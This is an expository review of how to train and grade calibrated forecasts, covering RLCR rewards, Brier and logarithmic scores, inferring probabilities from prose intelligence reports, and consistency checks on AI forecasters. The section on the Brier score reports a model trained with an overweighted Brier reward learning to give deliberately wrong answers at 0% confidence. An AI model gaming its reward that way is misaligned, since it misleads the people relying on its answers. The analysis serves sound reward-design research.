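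Training with the RLCR reward reduced calibration error more than telling the model to think about its uncertainty. On the reading test, instructions alone reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR had an error of 0.09, even when Damani and colleagues told it to skip reasoning about its uncertainty.

They also checked whether the model's confidence in competing answers to the same question added up to no more than 100%. The sums were close to 100% on the familiar reading test but often higher on unfamiliar tests, although less so than with the correctness-only reward. A model with this fault might well give an event and its complement probabilities that add up to more than 100%, so its forecast would depend on which one the question named.

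### Why the Brier score alone is a bad reward for answers

The Brier score is symmetric, so it gives both wordings of a forecast the same score. When a model chooses its own answer, this symmetry also lets it get a perfect score for a wrong answer by assigning that answer 0% confidence. For example, "The capital of Australia is Paris, 0% confidence" scores as well as "The capital of Australia is Canberra, 100% confidence".

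Tan and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards and measured its accuracy on a similar reading task:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, with double weight on the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% |
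| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell most on the hard questions, as the mathematics predicts. If a model has a probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward under RLCR is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is never negative, so trying to answer correctly is always at least as good as giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. With double weight on the Brier score, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The deliberately wrong answer then earns more, and by the end of training the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, though, the double-weighted reward barely changed accuracy.

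RLCR's reward can also be understood as a mixture of quizzes, each with its own threshold t. In each quiz, a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. The model states one confidence and must answer every quiz whose t is lower. If it understates its confidence, it skips quizzes worth answering, and if it overstates its confidence, it answers quizzes it should have skipped. Averaging the points over all values of t, with a weight of 2(1 − t), gives exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that a model never gains from answering wrongly on purpose under rewards built from such quizzes.

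RLCR's bonus for correctness is unsuitable for grading yes-or-no forecasts if the forecaster chooses the wording, because rewording the same forecast can change its score. If A wins, "70% A wins" earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, while "30% A loses" earns 0 − 0.09 = −0.09. The Brier score works as a reward by itself if the organisers name the event, as they do in forecasting tournaments, because the forecaster then can't choose an answer that it knows is wrong.

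Later methods change how the model learns its confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes one called DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because the two goals can conflict. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as with its answer. *CalibraRL* (2026), which concerns models that look up documents before answering, combines a penalty based on the Brier score with a reward for declining to answer when appropriate. Removing either part made the two models tested less truthful on average.

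Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that already have answers. A model can learn from thousands of such questions in a day, but forecasts of real events take time to resolve.

### From calibrated numbers to calibrated prose

A model that gives good percentages may still write misleading sentences. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models used few hedges.

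In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model based on Llama 2 7B by scoring the prose it wrote. The model wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. During training, the reader was another trained model, because asking people each time would have been too slow and expensive.

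This reward avoids the problem with deliberately wrong answers, because the model earns more only by leading the reader towards the truth. The reward is also the same whether the paragraph describes something as 70% likely to be true or 30% likely to be false, provided that the reader draws the same conclusion. If the wording does affect the reader, the reward favors the wording that leads that reader to the most accurate probability.

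Human readers also made better-calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of models trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew. However, many of the paragraphs contained explicit numbers, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", so the result is weaker evidence about phrases like "a real chance".

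Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, instead trained models to state their confidence as numbers, then had a second model turn those numbers into hedges. They scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the stated confidence matched how often the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.54 to 0.83, and it stayed at 0.83 after the numbers were reworded as hedges. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 with training, then fell to 0.82 after the rewording.

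By this measure, then, little was lost in turning numbers into words. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and "I'm certain" would still match its consistency perfectly. Human judges preferred the rewritten text to an earlier method's text in at least 95% of comparisons on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. They did not estimate probabilities from the text, so their preference doesn't show that the hedges led readers to the right numbers.

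## A procedure for grading forecasts written in prose

Suppose a chatbot writes that a housing bill "has a real chance of passing, though opposition is hardening". To grade this forecast, someone has to decide what counts as passing and by when, turn "a real chance" into a probability, and compare that probability with the result. If one grader does all this after the vote, the wording can bias every part of the grade. A safer procedure separates these steps, leaving some to a formula and others to people who don't know the result.

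The steps have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Step | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Define the event, deadline and polarity | Choosing a flattering definition or wording afterwards | Common practice; the case for fixing polarity is arithmetic |
| Ask for a number | Readers interpret words differently | Tested by rounding numbers, not by having people forecast in words |
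| Infer a number from prose | Credit or blame for a phrase's direction | Tested on intelligence documents, but the benefit of hiding the outcome is inferred |
| Score with a formula | Favouring the wording that matches the outcome | Mathematical proof |
| Grade the reasoning with the outcome hidden | Hindsight | Inferred |
| Split the wordings between graders | Favouring the wording that matches the outcome, when people must give an overall rating | Inferred from one experiment's results |
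| Ask an AI for the complement too | Forecasts that depend on the question's polarity | Tested as a way to find contradictions, but not shown to improve accuracy |

### Define the event first

Organisers should fix the event, the deadline and the polarity before anyone knows the result. Stastny and Lehner did this for US intelligence reports in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018). They illustrate their method with an invented passage warning that two armed groups might clash, leading to widespread fighting. The matching question is whether there will be a lethal confrontation before January 1, 2014. They define a lethal confrontation as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least ten on each side.

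A precise definition stops graders from stretching or narrowing the event to suit the result, but it can fail to capture what the forecaster meant. If the fighting killed 90 people, the answer would be "no", though many readers would say the report was right.

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) reports that some people who write prose forecasts dislike precise definitions because they leave out part of the meaning. One forecast said that Iran would probably end up "backing down" over its nuclear programme. The phrase implies that Iran would accept less than it wanted, but a question about whether Iran would sign an agreement would not capture that. Organisers can recover some of the lost meaning by writing several questions about the same passage.

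Vague events have a cost too. Lehner and colleagues kept the documents' own wording and had raters research whether each of 237 events had occurred. When two raters both reached a verdict, they agreed only 79% of the time, and 50 events ended up without a usable verdict. If the raters were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each one's accuracy a must satisfy

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.79

which gives about 88%. Roughly one verdict in eight was therefore wrong, although correcting for this barely changed the measured calibration.

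### Ask for a number

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and estimate how much accuracy forecasts lose through such vagueness.

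They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a verbal category would cover. With three equal categories, for example, 90% becomes 83.3%. They then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. The table shows the median increase across questions:

| Verbal scale | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
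|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 22.1% | 9.9% | 141.7% |
| Three categories | 7.3% | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Seven official US intelligence categories | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The largest percentage increases look worse than they are because good forecasters start with very small Brier scores. Suppose a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. With two categories, her forecast becomes 25% and her score rises from 0.0004 to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times higher but still good. The official scale does better than seven equal categories because its end categories are narrow, so a 2% forecast stays close to 2%.

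Rounding numerical forecasts consistently makes them worse, so the extra detail is not arbitrary. This answers the common objection that numbers suggest more precision than forecasters really have. Friedman and colleagues quote an intelligence textbook that asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, except in conviction. The objection is stronger against very fine distinctions, since rounding to the official seven categories made the typical forecaster's score less than 1% worse. Across all forecasters, rounding slightly improved the median score for the most extreme forecasts, those below about 14% or above about 86%.

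These figures probably understate the loss from using words, because the calculation assumes that every reader takes "likely" to mean the same probability. Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs understood "a fair chance" differently, and rounding can't measure the harm from that kind of misunderstanding. But nobody in the tournament forecast in words, so we can't tell from the data whether people think differently when they do. The forecasts were also short-term, made 76 days on average before the question closed.

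Forecasters can give advice along with a number, which answers another objection, that asking for numbers loses the useful advice words carry. If a forecaster writes "About 30%, so plan for a defeat", graders can score the 30% and judge the advice separately.

An LLM will readily give a probability, but it may use only a few distinct values. In a test described in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B wrote 960 probabilities using only eight different values, and 70% of its answers were either 5% or 95%. Organisers can easily check for this by counting the distinct values in a model's record.

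### Infer a number when there is only prose

If nobody can ask the forecaster for a probability, readers can infer one from the text. Lehner and colleagues tested this on 14 documents about international politics. Nine came from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three came from the defence publisher Jane's, and two were declassified National Intelligence Estimates, which present the joint judgment of US intelligence agencies.

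The procedure began with a list of the events that each document predicted. Readers estimated what probability the document gave to each event, regardless of what they themselves believed. Other people then researched what had happened. They saw only a list of events written in the past tense, so they didn't know which ones the documents had called likely.

Three readers covered all 14 documents. Where all three gave an answer, their intraclass correlation was 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no reliable agreement. It was 0.62 for six readers of the two Estimates. Some readers also tended to give higher numbers than others, and the main three had averages ranging from 62% to 71%, so it is best to use the same readers for every forecaster in a comparison.

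Vague sentences could produce wide disagreement. One Estimate said that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Readers put the chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 30% and 50%, and the raters then disagreed about whether it had.

Readers should infer these probabilities before they know the result, since someone who knows that an event happened may decide that "a fair chance" must have meant a high one. Lehner and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing documents that people read years later with three that they read near the start of the forecast period. The older Stratfor forecasts looked less accurate than those in the three new documents, also from Stratfor, although knowing the results should have made them look more accurate. The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.38 for the older documents and 0.31 for the new ones.

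This is weak evidence that hindsight does no harm, because the documents varied so much. Among the three that people read in advance, the average error was 0.10 for Sudan, 0.24 for South Africa and 0.63 for Iran and Iraq. Hiding the outcome is still a sensible precaution, but it requires readers to read the documents before the outcome is known, or organisers to find people who haven't followed the subject.

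The inferred probabilities were fairly well calibrated, differing from the share of events that happened by an average of 11 percentage points. Other studies found similar calibration when experts gave numbers themselves. But the documents' writers chose whether to predict that an event would happen or that it wouldn't, and they sometimes described an unlikely event as a likely non-event. Restating only some forecasts this way can make errors cancel, so part of the good calibration may come from the wording.

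Calibration was much worse in Stastny and Lehner's study, where only 18 of the 99 events happened. Of the 24 events with inferred probabilities around 70%, only eight happened. They suspect that their questions were unusually hard. Their example questions all ask whether something *will* happen, and if the rest did too, overestimates would have been less likely to cancel out.

### Keep readers' own beliefs out

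Stastny and Lehner used inferred probabilities to compare 41 intelligence reports with a prediction market open to analysts from several US agencies. Five experienced analysts read the reports and inferred the probabilities. Each question had at most four readers, and 16 questions had only one. The inferred probabilities differed from the outcome by 0.416 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market.

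The market had more recent news than the reports, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. When readers adjusted their inferences for events since publication, the error fell only to 0.394.

The readers' disagreement is a bigger problem. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their answers differed by 50 percentage points or more. Stastny and Lehner treat wide disagreement as evidence that a report made no meaningful forecast. This rule is useful for graders too, because averaging one reader's 20% and another's 80% gives 50%, which matches neither reader's understanding.

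Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argues that the inferred probabilities partly measured the readers' own opinions. Each reader had given a personal forecast just before inferring the report's, and the two had a correlation of 0.52. Mandel also calculated Brier scores from the study's data:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
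| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Inferred from the report and later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

On their own, the readers did about as well as the market. Their later forecasts look better than the market's, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

Stastny and Lehner tested whether readers' own beliefs influenced their inferences by comparing people who read the same report. A reader's personal and inferred probabilities fell on the same side of the average inference for that question 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if personal beliefs had no influence. Personal beliefs therefore had some influence, though probably less than the correlation of 0.52 suggests. The correlation is weaker evidence because a report's authors and readers both know something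 about the event, so they would tend to agree even if the readers inferred perfectly.

Organisers can reduce the leak by not asking readers for their own forecasts first. Lehner and colleagues also recommend including some readers who know little about the subject, though these readers may misunderstand technical passages.

### Score the number

Once a reader has turned the forecast into a probability, a proper score such as the Brier score can grade it the same way whether the forecast says the event will happen or that it won't. If there are several readers, organisers need to decide in advance whether to score the average probability or average the readers' separate scores.

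Suppose three readers think a phrase means 20%, 50% and 80%, and the event happens. Their average is 50%, which scores 0.25. Scored separately, their answers get 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, for an average of 0.31. In general,

average of the scores = score of the average + variance of the readers' probabilities

Here the variance is 0.06. Averaging the scores penalizes the forecaster for the confusion that a vague phrase causes, but scoring the average does not. Publishing both scores shows how much of a bad grade comes from unclear writing.

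### Have people grade the reasoning without the outcome

No formula can measure whether a forecaster used good evidence, and a single result is little help in judging it. People can judge the evidence, but they should do so without knowing the result, so that they can't favour a forecast for mentioning it.

Hiding the outcome also helps graders judge the forecaster by what she could have known. According to Anderson, Leventhal and colleagues (2019) in *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*, people who assess someone else's judgment should set aside information that person didn't have. Graders who don't know the outcome have less to set aside. Nobody appears to have tested whether hiding the outcome improves how people grade the reasoning behind forecasts. Hiding it is also impractical for famous events unless people grade the forecast beforehand.

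Hiding the result doesn't remove every framing effect. People put more trust in a forecaster who says 70% than in one who says 30%, even before the event. Organisers can delete the probability from the text, but then graders can't judge whether it follows from the evidence. One solution is to have graders grade the evidence before they see the probability.

Organisers can also measure whether the reasoning helps people forecast. Stastny and Lehner asked readers for their own probabilities before and after reading each report. The later forecast was more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, not a significant difference. But in 37 cases readers moved away from the probability they had inferred from the report, and 32 of those moves improved their accuracy. These readers may have learned from the analysis while rejecting its conclusion.

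That result partly supports forecasters who say their prose is more valuable than the probabilities in it. The reports may not explain the whole result, though, because readers also had to think about recent events between their two forecasts.

### Split the wordings when people must give an overall rating

An organisation that needs a single human rating, perhaps to compare with a formula's score, can show each forecast in one polarity to half of the graders and in the opposite polarity to the other half, then average the two groups' ratings. Whatever the result, one wording names what happened and the other doesn't, so every forecast gets the same mix of favourable and unfavourable wording.

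Yeung's bus-pass experiment included both wordings and both results, so it is possible to work out what this method would have done:

| Result | Brier score | "70% pass" | "30% fail" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.09 | 5.97 | 3.79 | 4.88 |
| Failed | 0.49 | 2.64 | 3.74 | 3.19 |

The better forecast has a clearly higher average, 4.88 against 3.19. It also scores higher when the same calculation is applied to the ratings subjects gave when they imagined the opposite result (about 4.7 against 3.4).

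Splitting the graders between the two wordings doesn't require more people, since ten graders can form two groups of five. Someone does have to prepare both versions, and the method won't work with a single grader.

The method may be less reliable for forecasts that are closer in accuracy, because ratings of incongruent forecasts did not change steadily with the stated probability in Yeung's later experiment. Averaging removes the advantage of one polarity over the other, but if graders ignore a difference between two forecasts, the averaged ratings won't reflect it either.

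Once the result is known, a simpler alternative is to restate every forecast as the probability it gave to what happened. In the bus-pass experiment, this would compare "70% pass" after a pass (5.97) with "30% fail" after a failure (3.74), a gap of 2.23 points, which is larger than the 1.69 points from averaging. This method is also untested, and it doesn't work for ratings people give before the event.

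Showing both wordings to the same grader is weaker than splitting them between graders, because the first wording a grader sees keeps influencing them. When Yeung revealed the second wording, much of the difference between the groups remained, and the average across them fell only from 2.68 to 2.65. Revealing the other wording may therefore add little if organisers have already split the wordings.

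The wording subjects started with even affected how natural each wording sounded to them. Those who started with "80% CTS" found it more natural than "20% NRT", while those who started with "20% NRT" rated the two about equally.

### Ask an AI forecaster for the complement

Organisers can ask an AI for the probability that a bill will pass and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that it will fail. If the answers are p and q, the error is

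δ = p + q − 1

A model that gives a 70% chance to an outcome and a 40% chance to its opposite has an error of 0.10, because the two add up to 1.10 instead of 1. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that probability theory alone doesn't require answers from separate conversations to agree. The check tests whether the model's number depends on the wording, so the prompts must otherwise give the same information. If one prompt mentions another forecaster's 60% chance of passing, the other should mention a 40% chance of failing.

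Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured such errors by the profit that a trader could guarantee. Suppose a model gives both passing and failing a 60% chance. A trader could sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. Their actual measure assumes a market whose prices adjust as people trade:

profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

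The measure penalises errors more heavily near 0% and 100%, which makes it well suited to estimates of rare harms. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, while answers of 89% and 1% score about 0.06, although the sum of each pair is ten points away from 100%.

Paleka and colleagues counted a pair as a failure if the profit was at least 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting websites and 52% of pairs based on news articles. But it failed about as often (56% and 53%) when the second question was a paraphrase of the first. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from general instability rather than difficulty with complements. Organisers should also repeat the original question, to measure how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

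Newer results depend on the model and the task. Yang and colleagues found good consistency across rival outcomes of one event, such as different teams winning a championship, but this may be easier than answering opposite questions separately. *Beyond Calibration* tested how models label items rather than how they forecast. In that test, Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to totals that differed from 100% by an average of 12 points. Most of its 480 pairs were within ten points, but in 57 it put both probabilities on the same side of 50%.

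A forecaster that always says 50% passes the check every time, so passing doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate. In Paleka and colleagues' study, models with smaller complement errors tended to have better Brier scores on the website questions (a correlation of 0.60) but not on the news questions (−0.36). A check involving conditional probabilities (the chance of one event if another happens) was a better guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions.

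If the two answers disagree, organisers can average p and 1 − q. For answers of 70% and 40%, this gives a 65% chance of passing, whichever question came first. The combined forecast's Brier score is always better than the average of the two separate scores, by (δ/2)². Here that is only 0.0025, so doubling the number of questions probably won't add much accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also found that correcting a model's contradictions did not reliably improve its forecasts.

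Related questions can expose errors that the complement check misses. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Both forecasts could pass the complement check. But anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so graders can know before the election that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.
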